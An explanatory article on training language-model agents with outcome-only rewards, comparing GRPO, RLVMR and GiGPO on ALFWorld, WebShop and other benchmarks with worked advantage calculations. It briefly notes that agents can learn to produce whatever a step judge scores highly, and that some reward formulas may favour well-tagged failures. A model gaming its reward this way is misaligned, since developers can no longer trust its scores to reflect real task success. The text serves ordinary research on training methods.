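# Training language model agents on final success alone: unseen tasks, invalid actions and flawed reasoning

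## How an agent is trained on final success alone

A language model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many turns. At each turn, the agent reads a text observation of the environment's current state and writes an action, which a program carries out. Such agents repair software, shop on websites and operate everyday applications. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to success, failure or the step limit.

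Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest scoring rule gives a single reward at the end if the task succeeded. This rule is easy to apply because it only requires checking the final state. But an agent can open the same cupboard four times, misjudge its location and still receive the full reward if it completes the task.

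Researchers disagree about how much training on final success alone affects an agent's success on new tasks, its invalid actions and the soundness of its reasoning. Some think individual steps need their own rewards. Others think the final reward is enough if an algorithm divides the credit among the steps. A third group would keep the reward and the credit assignment as they are, but sample each task more widely and update the model more steadily. All three approaches start from the same training loop.

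### A household task, step by step

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a set of simulated homes into a text game. The agent types commands such as "go to", "take", "open" or "clean", and the game returns a sentence built from a template. Current agents also reason in writing before each command. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the agent's prompt contains the task, the number of steps so far, the last two observations and their accompanying actions, the current observation and the commands now available. The agent must think step by step, then mark one command as its choice.

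The rollout below is invented, in the style of ALFWorld. The task is to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and it comes from an example prompt by Feng and colleagues.

| Step | Action | Observation returned | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to cabinet 1 | You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is closed. | |
| 2 | open cabinet 1 | You open the cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is empty. | |
| 3 | close cabinet 1 | You close the cabinet 1. | |
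| 4 | open cabinet 1 | You open the cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is empty. | **repeated** |
| 5 | go to countertop 1 | On the countertop 1, you see a mug 1, and a spoon 2. | |
| 6 | take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the mug 1. | |
| 7 | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Nothing happens. | **invalid** |
| 8 | inventory | You are carrying: mug 1. | **ineffective** |
| 9 | go to sinkbasin 1 | You arrive at sinkbasin 1. | |
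| 10 | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean the mug 1. | |
| 11 | go to coffeemachine 1 | You arrive at coffeemachine 1. | |
| 12 | put mug 1 on coffeemachine 1 | You put the mug 1 on the coffeemachine 1. | |

At step 7 the agent is at the countertop and tries to use a sink elsewhere in the kitchen. The action is invalid because the environment does not allow it from where the agent is. A misspelt command, or an output with no command, would also be invalid. The inventory check at step 8 is an ineffective action because the environment accepts it but nothing in the room changes. Step 4 is a repeated action, since the agent had already opened that cabinet, found it empty and shut it.

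Step 10 is harder to classify. It repeats the command from step 7 word for word, but the agent is now at the sink and the command works. Studies differ on whether to count a repeated command if the state has changed, so two papers can report different rates for identical behaviour. ALFWorld also returns "Nothing happens" both after a failed command and after one that leaves the state unchanged, so counting that string combines invalid and ineffective actions.

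The same reply also gives the agent little help. Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent which always picks its most probable output tends to repeat a failed command, since the observation doesn't suggest a better one. Short memory may add to this. If the prompt includes only the past two turns, step 7 is no longer in it by step 10, and some of the repetition in published runs may come more from the prompt's design than from what the agent learned from the reward.

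### The four environments

Most of the evidence comes from four text environments.

**ALFWorld** has six types of household task: put an object somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, clean an object and put it somewhere, heat one and put it somewhere, cool one and put it somewhere, or put away two objects of the same kind. A rollout normally stops at 50 steps. The agent succeeds when it reaches the goal state, such as a clean mug in the coffee machine.

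**ScienceWorld** has the agent carry out elementary-school science experiments, such as melting a substance or testing whether a fork conducts electricity. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built 30 tasks on ten topics, set in ten connected locations, and stopped each rollout at 100 steps. The score rises from 0 as the agent meets subgoals and reaches 1 when it completes the task.

**WebShop** (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shop with about 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a written request, searches, clicks through pages, picks options such as size and colour, and buys one item. Feng and colleagues allow the agent 15 steps. A purchase gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request, and only a score of 1 counts as success.

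**AppWorld** is the hardest of the four. The agent operates nine simulated everyday applications, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, by writing Python code that can call any of 457 functions. The benchmark has 750 tasks, according to *ProST* (2025). Rollouts stop at 30 steps in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). Hidden unit tests, which are small programs, inspect the final state of the applications, and the task succeeds only if every test passes.

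### What earns a reward

An outcome reward is given once, at the end of a rollout, for whether the task succeeded. A process reward is given for individual steps, based on their quality or the progress they make. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) combines the two in a typical way. A second model judges each step several times in light of what happened next, and the step's reward is the final outcome plus the average of those judgements. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual trade-off. Outcome rewards are simple and scale well but ignore the reasoning. Process rewards give finer guidance, but they require a more complicated design and more computation, and the model may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

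Some rewards fall between the two definitions. Yao and colleagues score a WebShop purchase by the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the product meets, and scale the score down if it is the wrong type of product. One request is for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in the rain, has puffy soles and costs under 90 dollars, which makes two attributes, one option and a price limit. A white, waterproof, soft-soled sneaker at 60 dollars would meet three of these four requirements and score 0.75, whereas a strict outcome reward would give it zero.

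Papers that train on AppWorld also define the reward differently. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, distinguish a dense reward, the fraction of unit tests passed, from a sparse reward, which is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, and they train on the sparse one. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on the dense one. Both rewards arrive only at the end, and people describe both as outcome rewards, but only the sparse one trains an agent on final success alone, since an agent that passes five tests out of six gets 0 from it and 0.83 from the dense one.

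Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent's model on demonstrations and uses no reward. Developers record the demonstrations from a person, a hand-written program or a stronger model, then train the agent's model to give the demonstrator's next action a high probability. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in ALFWorld with a reward for completing the goal. Their agent had to compose commands token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and made no meaningful progress. They estimated that a random ten-token command had about a 7 in 10⁴⁴ chance of being valid, and trained the agent to imitate a rule-based expert instead.

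Pretrained language models removed that obstacle, because they can write a sensible command before any training in the environment. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks from a plain prompt. Reinforcement learning raised that to 72.8% without demonstrations, using a reward that came almost entirely from final success.

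### How a reward changes the model

The model's parameters, written θ, define a policy π: a rule that gives every possible output a probability, given the task and what the agent has in front of it. Training changes θ by following the policy gradient. In words, it lets the agent run, takes each action the agent wrote, and shifts the parameters to make that action more probable or less probable next time. The direction and size of the shift depend on a number called the advantage. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. As a formula:

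$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,x)\right]$$

Here x is the task, s_t is the state the agent sees at step t, a_t is the action it writes, and A_t is the advantage of that action. The term with the logarithm is the change to the parameters that would raise the probability of a_t fastest. The sum runs over the T steps of a rollout, and 𝔼 is the average over rollouts from the current policy.

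In this formula, an action is the agent's whole output for the turn, including its written reasoning and its command. Pu and colleagues mask out the text that the environment returned, so the update applies only to what the agent wrote, which includes both thinking and code. A command and the reasoning that led to it therefore receive the same advantage, whether the reasoning was good or bad.

The advantage has to come from somewhere. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect from each state, and compares what happened with the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which appeared in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning, drops the critic. It runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For a group of N rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_N, the advantage of rollout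 i is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

that is, the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The attempts differ because the model samples its outputs at random according to their probabilities, so eight runs from the same starting room soon part ways. No subscript t appears on the right-hand side. As *My FAULT* (2026) describes it, GRPO gives the rollout's advantage to all of its steps.

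Two safeguards, clipping and a penalty, complete the objective that GRPO maximises. The action at step t of rollout i contributes

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

and the objective is the expected average of these contributions over all the steps and rollouts in a group, minus the penalty:

$$\overline{C}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

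The ratio ρ is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. These probabilities differ when developers save computation by making several updates from one batch of rollouts. Clipping limits how much those updates can change the policy. For example, if ε is 0.2 and an action had a probability of 0.10 when the agent generated it, the objective stops growing once the probability rises to 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 if it is negative. Pu and colleagues make only one update per batch, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

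The last term is the KL penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with this divergence, and the coefficient β sets its strength. It limits how far the model drifts over the whole of training, in addition to the limit that clipping places on changes within each batch.

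### Two successes in eight attempts

Suppose the agent attempts the mug task eight times and succeeds twice. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. A reward of 10 for each success would give the same advantages, because the factor of ten cancels. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

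If the twelve-step rollout in the table is one of the two successes, all twelve actions get +1.73, including opening the empty cabinet a second time, trying to wash the mug from across the room and checking the inventory. So does whatever reasoning led the agent to skip the walk to the sink. In one of the failed rollouts, the agent may have found the mug and washed it properly before putting it in the wrong place, but those correct steps get −0.58 along with the wrong one. Wang, Song and colleagues object to GRPO because it gives good and bad steps in a rollout the same credit.

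The problem can look worse in a single group than it may be over many. Suppose an idle action occurs once in each of the eight rollouts, always in the same state. The two successes contribute +1.73 each and the six failures −0.58 each, which cancel. If the action occurs once in both successes but in only three of the failures, the total is +1.73, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Such accidents happen easily with eight rollouts. Over many groups, they should even out for an action that makes no difference. An action that wastes enough steps to make some rollouts hit the limit should appear less often among the successes and so become less likely. Much of the dispute over outcome rewards is about whether this averaging works well enough, and fast enough, at the scale people can afford.

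Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the push depend on how rare the result was. With four successes in eight, each success gets +1. With one in eight, the lone success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as extra weight on tasks where the outcomes vary little, and reports a proposal to drop the division for that reason. Feng and colleagues tried their own method with and without the division, and found that leaving it out helped on some of the harder tasks and made little difference elsewhere. Without the division, GRPO becomes a rescaled form of RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), another common method, which compares each rollout with the mean of the others. With two successes in eight, RLOO gives each success +0.86 and each failure −0.29, the same three-to-one ratio as GRPO.

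If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The model then learns nothing from the outcome reward, even if one rollout carried a clean mug to within one step of the coffee machine and another only opened and shut a drawer fifty times. Eight successes also give advantages of zero, though the agent then has less left to learn. How often all the advantages in a group are zero depends on the difficulty of the task and the size of the group.

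In the worst case, the agent learns almost nothing. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and found that its success rate in ScienceWorld was still close to zero after extensive reinforcement learning, as one would expect if every attempt failed in nearly every group. They first had to use supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations so that reinforcement learning had some successes to learn from.

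### What "outcome-only" means in practice

Feng and colleagues released their training code as verl-agent, and its settings have become a common default. The reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, with 0.1 subtracted for each invalid action. The KL penalty coefficient is 0.01. Each training iteration runs eight rollouts on each of 16 tasks, or 128 in all, so a full run of 150 iterations has 19,200 rollouts. Wang, Song and colleagues use the same rewards and also run eight rollouts per task in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

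The penalty of 0.1 is easy to overlook because Wang, Song and colleagues describe their agent as receiving no reward before the end of the rollout, and mention the penalty later, among the implementation details of their experiments. The practice is not confined to users of verl-agent. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which trains a web-search agent on whether its final answer is correct, also ends a rollout with a reward of 0 as soon as the agent writes a tool call in the wrong format. Many runs that their authors or later readers describe as outcome-only therefore also penalise invalid actions, so a fall in invalid actions during such a run is weak evidence about the effect of the final reward alone. Pu and colleagues, who report no auxiliary credit signal, come closer to training on the final reward alone.

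The 0.1 penalty for an invalid action has little effect in a group with mixed results, where a success earns 10. If one of the six failed rollouts in the example contains a single invalid action, its advantage moves from about −0.58 to −0.60. The penalty matters much more when every rollout fails. Feng and colleagues define a rollout's return as the sum of all its rewards, so if all eight rollouts fail and just one contains an invalid action, seven returns are 0 and one is −0.1. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation magnifies this difference, giving the seven rollouts advantages of +0.38 each and the eighth −2.65. The resulting update is as large as if one rollout had failed and seven had succeeded, but it only trains the agent to write valid commands. Ineffective and repeated actions incur no such penalty, so training does not discourage them in the same way.

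### Degrees of novelty

Claims that a trained agent "generalises" can mean quite different things, depending on how far the test lies from the training tasks.

The test closest to training uses new instances of the task types the agent trained on. For example, an agent that has learned to clean objects and put them away may face a different object in a different kitchen. ALFWorld's "unseen" test set is of this kind. Its 134 tasks take place in rooms the agent never trained in, but they are of the same six types as the training tasks. ScienceWorld's standard split also keeps the task types and changes the details, so the agent may have to melt a substance that was absent from training.

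A test on unseen task types keeps the familiar environment but changes the kind of task. A developer might train an agent on five of ALFWorld's task types, hold out all the heating tasks, and then ask the agent to put a hot potato on the countertop. The rooms and the form of the commands are familiar, but the agent has never been rewarded for using the microwave. AppWorld's "challenge" set of 417 tasks is close to this level, since its tasks need applications that do not occur in training, but the agent still writes Python in the same simulated world.

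An unseen environment has its own observations and actions. An agent trained to carry mugs around a kitchen might now have to click on products in a page of search results. Liu and colleagues distinguish unseen environments from held-out tasks in the training environment, and they point out that much of the published evidence for generalisation after reinforcement learning concerns held-out tasks. Their held-out category includes both new kitchens and new kinds of chore. These are worth separating because an agent could do well in a new kitchen by repeating a routine that training rewarded, but it would have no such routine for a new kind of chore.

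## The view that individual steps must be rewarded

An agent doing an unfamiliar household chore has to search the rooms sensibly, notice when a command has failed and change its approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVMR* that a reward for final success doesn't reliably teach this. It reinforces whatever steps came before the success, including wasteful or badly reasoned ones, so the agent finds solutions without learning to reason coherently. They call this **inefficient exploration** and blame it for agents that are brittle and fail to generalise. To fix it, they keep the outcome reward and add a process reward for steps that show planning, exploration or recovery from a mistake.

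### Why good and bad steps might not average out

The argument for rewarding individual steps starts from the fact that GRPO gives every step of a rollout equal credit. One incomplete reply is that this evens out over many groups, and that actions which waste too many steps become less likely.

The mug rollout took only 12 of the 50 steps allowed, so the agent could have opened and closed the empty cabinet for another 38 steps and still earned the full reward. The outcome reward discourages a wasteful habit only when the habit makes the agent fail. The same habit could cause failure on an unfamiliar task, where the agent must look in more places and has fewer steps to spare.

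A habit that all the attempts share is also hard to remove, because the credit it gets from successful attempts cancels the blame it gets from failed ones. Running more attempts helps only if they differ. In *DPEPO*, a paper on training agents to explore several copies of an environment at once, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that repeated attempts at a task tend to converge on similar actions even when the sampling is more random.

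These gaps explain how a bad habit could survive training. Training would reinforce the habit only if it appeared more often in successes than in failures, whether by chance or because it sometimes helps.

### The diagnosis

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare agents trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations with agents trained by GRPO. The fine-tuned agents work efficiently but do poorly on tasks unlike those they were trained on. The GRPO agents generalise better but repeat themselves and issue invalid actions. They also find that using a larger model does not solve the problem.

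Zhang, Huang and colleagues report success rates for ALFWorld that fit the point about size. Training with GRPO gave an average of 72.0% with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 77.5% with the 7-billion-parameter version, while the smaller model trained with RLVMR reached 88.5%. Size mattered much more in ScienceWorld. GRPO's average rose from 15.2% with the smaller model to 35.3% with the larger one, about the same as the 35.9% that the smaller model reached with RLVMR. Success rates are only indirect evidence, because an agent can succeed more often and still waste steps.

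Other researchers have since counted the wasted steps. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents trained with GiGPO, the method of Feng and colleagues, which adds step-level credit to GRPO. The invalid action rate was 4.08% in ALFWorld and 0.14% in WebShop, while the repeated action rate was 45.31% in ALFWorld and 43.25% in WebShop. The paper seems to have used the 1.5-billion-parameter model, since it quotes that model's published success rates alongside these figures. The figures support the complaint about repetition much better than the complaint about invalid actions. If the runs kept the default penalty for invalid actions, that would help explain the difference.

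GRPO agents can also waste a large part of a failed attempt. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes six ALFWorld tasks, one of each type, on which a GRPO agent spent about 17 of 50 steps on actions that had no effect. The paper picked these six because only its own method solved them, so they illustrate how a GRPO agent fails but can't be used to estimate the share of wasted steps across all tasks. Some of the failures had little to do with repetition. In one, the agent heated a mug instead of a cup, and in another it handled only one of two pillows.

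### How RLVMR pays for steps

RLVMR stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable meta-reasoning rewards". Meta-reasoning here means the agent's management of its own work: deciding what to do next, checking progress and responding to errors. The rewards are verifiable because a program assigns them by fixed rules, so training needs no second model to judge each step. Training runs in four stages:

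1. Developers annotate a small set of demonstrations with tags and fine-tune the model on them. The agent learns to label its own steps as planning, exploration, reflection or monitoring.
2. The agent attempts tasks in the environment and tags its steps as it goes. It might tag a step as planning when it breaks the task into parts, as exploration when it looks for a missing object, as reflection when it responds to a failure, and as monitoring when it checks its progress.
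3. A program checks the tagged steps and rewards those that meet the rules. It also deducts reward when the output breaks the required format.
4. Training combines the step rewards with the reward for final success and updates the model without a critic.

An invented set of numbers shows what the combination can do. Suppose an exploration step scores 1 if the agent examines somewhere new and 0 if it goes back to somewhere it has already searched. Suppose also that 60% of the exploration steps in a group of rollouts score 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.49, so a step that examines somewhere new gets a step advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49, or +0.82, and a return to an old place gets −1.22. If training gives equal weight to the step and the outcome, the advantage of step t is

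$$A_t=\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\text{outcome}}+\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\text{step}}_t$$

The table applies this formula to the mug example, where two of eight attempts succeed, and to a group where all eight fail. In both cases, 60% of the exploration steps score 1.

| Step | In a success | In a failure | In an all-failed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step, GRPO alone | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Examine somewhere new | +1.27 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
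| Reopen an empty cabinet | +0.25 | −0.90 | −0.61 |

Reopening the cabinet is still reinforced slightly when the rollout succeeds, but a sensible search is now reinforced about five times as strongly. In a failed rollout, the sensible search is slightly reinforced instead of penalised. The last column may matter most, because there the agent still learns from the step reward to search new places. This helps on hard tasks, where most groups fail completely early in training.

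A rule for reflection could similarly reward the agent for walking to the sink after it fails to wash the mug. GRPO rewards that step no more than the failed attempt.

### Success on unfamiliar chores

The main result is for new kinds of chore, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 83.6% of tasks in the hardest unseen split. For this split in ALFWorld, the agent trains on four of the six task types and is tested on the other two (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*). Cheng, Li and colleagues give 56.3% for RLVMR on the same split with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against 29.7% for GRPO with an outcome reward. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The GRPO figure is a mean over four training runs with a 95% confidence interval of 26.3% to 33.1%, although the RLVMR figure has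 no measure of variation between runs.

The results on ScienceWorld support this view less strongly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter RLVMR agent's success rate fell from 67.2% on familiar tasks to 32.2% on new categories of task, while GRPO's fell from 49.1% to 26.6%. RLVMR's lead shrank from 18.1 to 5.6 percentage points.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute their gains to better reasoning, citing far fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. But the RLVMR agent also differed from a plain GRPO agent in how it began training, so something other than better reasoning may have changed its behaviour.

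### Demonstrations or step rewards?

Longer training does not explain RLVMR's advantage over the GRPO baseline. Cheng and colleagues report training RLVMR for 100 epochs and the baseline for 150.

The demonstrations are a more serious problem for the comparison. RLVMR first fine-tunes its agent on annotated examples, whereas Cheng and colleagues' GRPO agent starts from the ordinary Qwen model. The examples teach the agent to write tags, but they also show it how to carry out tasks. Demonstrations can make a large difference. Liu and colleagues' Llama agent, for example, stayed near zero in ScienceWorld until it had learned from expert demonstrations. The gap between 29.7% and 56.3% therefore combines the effects of the demonstrations and the step rewards. Separating them would require giving two agents the same demonstrations and tags, then rewarding only one for its steps.

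Cheng and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model tag its actions, as in RLVMR, and added rewards for the tagged steps. They do not describe training it on demonstrations first. Their program scored each step, then averaged the scores within the first, middle and last third of the rollout. The total reward was the unweighted average of these three averages and the outcome.

This raised success on familiar chores in new rooms from 71.1% to 85.4%. Success on the two held-out types of chore rose only from 29.7% to 30.5%, well within the variation between runs. If a lack of step rewards were the main reason GRPO agents fail on new kinds of task, success on the held-out types should have improved as well.

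The formula itself may be part of the problem. Success makes up only a quarter of the reward, so a failed rollout with perfect step scores earns 0.75, more than the 0.25 for a success whose steps all score zero. This can push an agent toward well-tagged failures. Cheng and colleagues used a second model to search for better ways of combining the same four numbers, and an agent trained with the formula it found reached 65.0% on the held-out types, compared with 56.3% for RLVMR.

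So step scores can help with unfamiliar chores, even without demonstrations, but the benefit depends heavily on how developers weigh the scores against success. Finding a good formula took 16 rounds of search with eight candidates in each, and almost every candidate required its own training run.

### Reasoning or its form?

The tags might also measure less than their names suggest. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the step score comes from a string match between the action and its tag, which doesn't check whether the agent's written reasoning is true or whether it led to the action. Suppose the agent writes that the mug must be in the fridge because coffee goes stale, tags the step as exploration and opens the fridge for the first time. A rule that rewards searching new places would reward this step even though the reasoning is nonsense. It would give no reward for a well-reasoned return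 to a cabinet the agent had searched carelessly.

One of the formulas that the search produced is hard to square with the idea that the scores measure sound reasoning:

$$R=g_1+\frac{g_2\,g_3}{2}-\frac{g_4}{3}$$

Here g₁ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the rollout. Because of the minus sign, high scores in the last third reduce the reward. A successful agent with perfect scores throughout earns about 1.17, but it would earn 1.5 if every step in the last third scored zero. Good reasoning should be rewarded as much at the end of a task as at the start. The formula would make more sense if the scores mostly tracked exploration, since an agent that is close to finishing should stop exploring.

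Another formula gave the step scores a weight of only 0.0001 for the first third of the rollout and less for the rest. An agent trained with it solved 86.5% of the tasks held out from training. A formula with much larger weights (a half, a quarter and an eighth) did only slightly better in each of three runs, with 87.5%, 87.9% and 89.3% of these tasks solved.

Step scores can still help when every attempt in a group fails. Even a weight of 0.0001 is enough to rank the failures and produce a large update, and the penalty for invalid actions can have the same effect. Much of the benefit of the tags may come from this ranking, which gives the agent something to learn from before it can succeed. That would be a good reason to use step rewards, but it has little to do with teaching the agent to reason coherently.

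The fall in redundant actions that Zhang, Chen and colleagues report has a similar weakness as evidence. If a rule rewards searching new places, the agent should repeat itself less whether or not its reasoning improves. Better recovery from errors is somewhat stronger evidence, because the agent has to respond to what went wrong. But it could also learn a few stock responses to "Nothing happens".

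An agent can also achieve high success without step rewards on the kinds of task it trains on. *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained with a reward for completing the task. It reached 97.78% in ALFWorld and issued far fewer invalid actions, while RLVMR's 7-billion-parameter agent reached between 91% and 92% on the familiar task types. The outcome-trained agent lost only 3.33% in unseen environments, though in ALFWorld these are usually new rooms with familiar chores. The case for step rewards is better on new kinds of chore, where RLVMR's lead over GRPO in ALFWorld is largest, but RLVMR's demonstrations also make the lead hardest to interpret there.

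## The view that credit must be divided among the steps

An agent rewarded for completing the task can solve nearly every ALFWorld task of the kinds it practised, so the reward may not be the problem. Many researchers think the problem is that GRPO spreads the reward evenly over every action. They argue that comparing the rollouts more closely can separate good steps from bad ones, without rules for scoring steps or an outside judge.

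There is a statistical argument for this view. GRPO compares each rollout with the group's average reward, which estimates how well the agent does from the start of the task. By step 30 the agent may be holding a clean mug beside the coffee machine. Success from there is almost certain, so the starting average is a poor standard for judging what it does next. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, work out the cost. Suppose training subtracts b(s) from the return of an action taken in state s, when b\*(s) would have given the least noisy update. The extra variance is

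$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(a)\|^2 \mid s\big]\,\big(b(s)-b^*(s)\big)^2$$

where g(a) is the change to the parameters that would raise the probability of action a fastest. The best value is usually close to the agent's average return from s, which changes as the task goes on, while GRPO's average stays fixed. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that the mismatch could become severe as they allowed the agent more turns. This is noise and not bias, so enough rollouts would average it out, but long tasks need more of them.

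### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), by Feng and colleagues, makes the comparison state by state, using rollouts that GRPO would collect anyway. Eight rollouts of one task start in the same room and often pass through the same states. Once they finish, a program finds each state that occurs more than once, within one rollout or across several, groups the actions taken from it, and compares what followed them.

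The comparison uses the discounted return, which counts a reward for less the longer it takes to arrive. If r_k is the reward at step k and γ is the discount factor, the return from step t of rollout i is

$$R_t^{(i)}=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k^{(i)}$$

Feng and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a success loses 5% of its value for every step that separates it from the action. If G(s) is the set of returns that followed state s, the step-level advantage is

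$$A^{S}\big(a_t^{(i)}\big)=\frac{R_t^{(i)}-\operatorname{mean}(G(s))}{\operatorname{std}(G(s))}$$

This is GRPO's formula applied to one state instead of a whole task. GiGPO then adds the result to the ordinary rollout-level advantage:

$$A\big(a_t^{(i)}\big)=A^{E}_i+\omega\,A^{S}\big(a_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here A^E is the advantage GRPO would give the whole rollout, and ω is a weight that Feng and colleagues set to 1 without tuning.

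Suppose two of eight attempts at the mug task succeed, and four of the eight pass through the same state, in which the agent is at the countertop holding the dirty mug. In one of these four, the agent heads for the sink and succeeds 5 steps later. In another, it goes back to the cabinets and circles for 20 steps, then heads for the sink and succeeds 5 steps later. The other two attempts fail. With a reward of 10 for success and a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the returns from this state are 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.74, 10 × 0.95²⁵ = 2.77, 0 and 0. Their mean is 2.63 and their standard deviation is 3.16.

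| What followed the action | Return | Step advantage | Rollout advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success 5 steps later | 7.74 | +1.62 | +1.73 | +3.35 |
| 20 steps of circling, then success | 2.77 | +0.05 | +1.73 | +1.78 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.83 | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.83 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

GiGPO scores circling below the direct route only because it discounts later rewards. With γ at 1, both successes would return 10 and both would get a step advantage of +1. Even with the discount, the turn back to the cabinets has a positive total because its rollout succeeded, so GiGPO still reinforces it, about half as strongly as the direct route.

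The method can also compare two moments in one rollout. In the twelve-step mug rollout, the agent sees the open, empty cabinet twice. The first time it shuts the door (step 3), and the second time it leaves for the countertop (step 5). Without the small penalty for the later invalid action, the returns are 6.30 and 6.98. If no other rollout reached that state, the step advantages are −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any difference between two returns to the same size. The total advantages are then +0.73 for shutting the door and +2.73 for leaving, whereas GRPO would have given both +1.73.

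### How large the gain is

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO and GiGPO, three times each, under identical settings. Replacing GRPO with GiGPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8% to 86.7% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 65.0% in WebShop. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% to 90.8% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 72.8% in WebShop. GiGPO's extra arithmetic took about half a second of each six-minute training iteration. Both methods started from the same model without demonstrations, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the evidence for RLVMR.

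Four later papers repeated some of these runs while testing their own methods: *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), *GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026) and *PTGPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table gives success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A dash means that the paper's GRPO figure matches Feng and colleagues' to the last decimal and so appears to be copied.

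| Runs by | GRPO, ALFWorld | GiGPO, ALFWorld | GRPO, WebShop | GiGPO, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| He and colleagues | – | 90.2% | – | 66.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 70.3% | 88.1% | 66.4% | 62.5% |
| Fan and Liu | 75.8% | 85.5% | 56.8% | 67.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 84.8% | – | 67.5% |

GRPO baseline results differ between papers by 5.5 percentage points in ALFWorld and by 9.6 in WebShop. The larger model shows a similar spread in ALFWorld, from 73.2% in the runs of Zhu and colleagues to 78.6% in those of He and colleagues. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Feng and colleagues report 67.1% for GRPO and Chen and colleagues report 73.9%. Some settings differ, such as the WebShop limit, which is 15 steps in some papers and 30 in others. Most of these figures are also averages over only three training runs. Many of the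 gains reported for new methods are no larger than these gaps, so comparisons mean little unless the runs come from the same paper.

By that standard, GiGPO's advantage in ALFWorld is well supported, at 13.9, 17.8 and 9.7 points in the three papers that ran both methods. In WebShop the differences are +8.2, −3.9 and +10.8 points, so the smaller model's gain there is much less certain.

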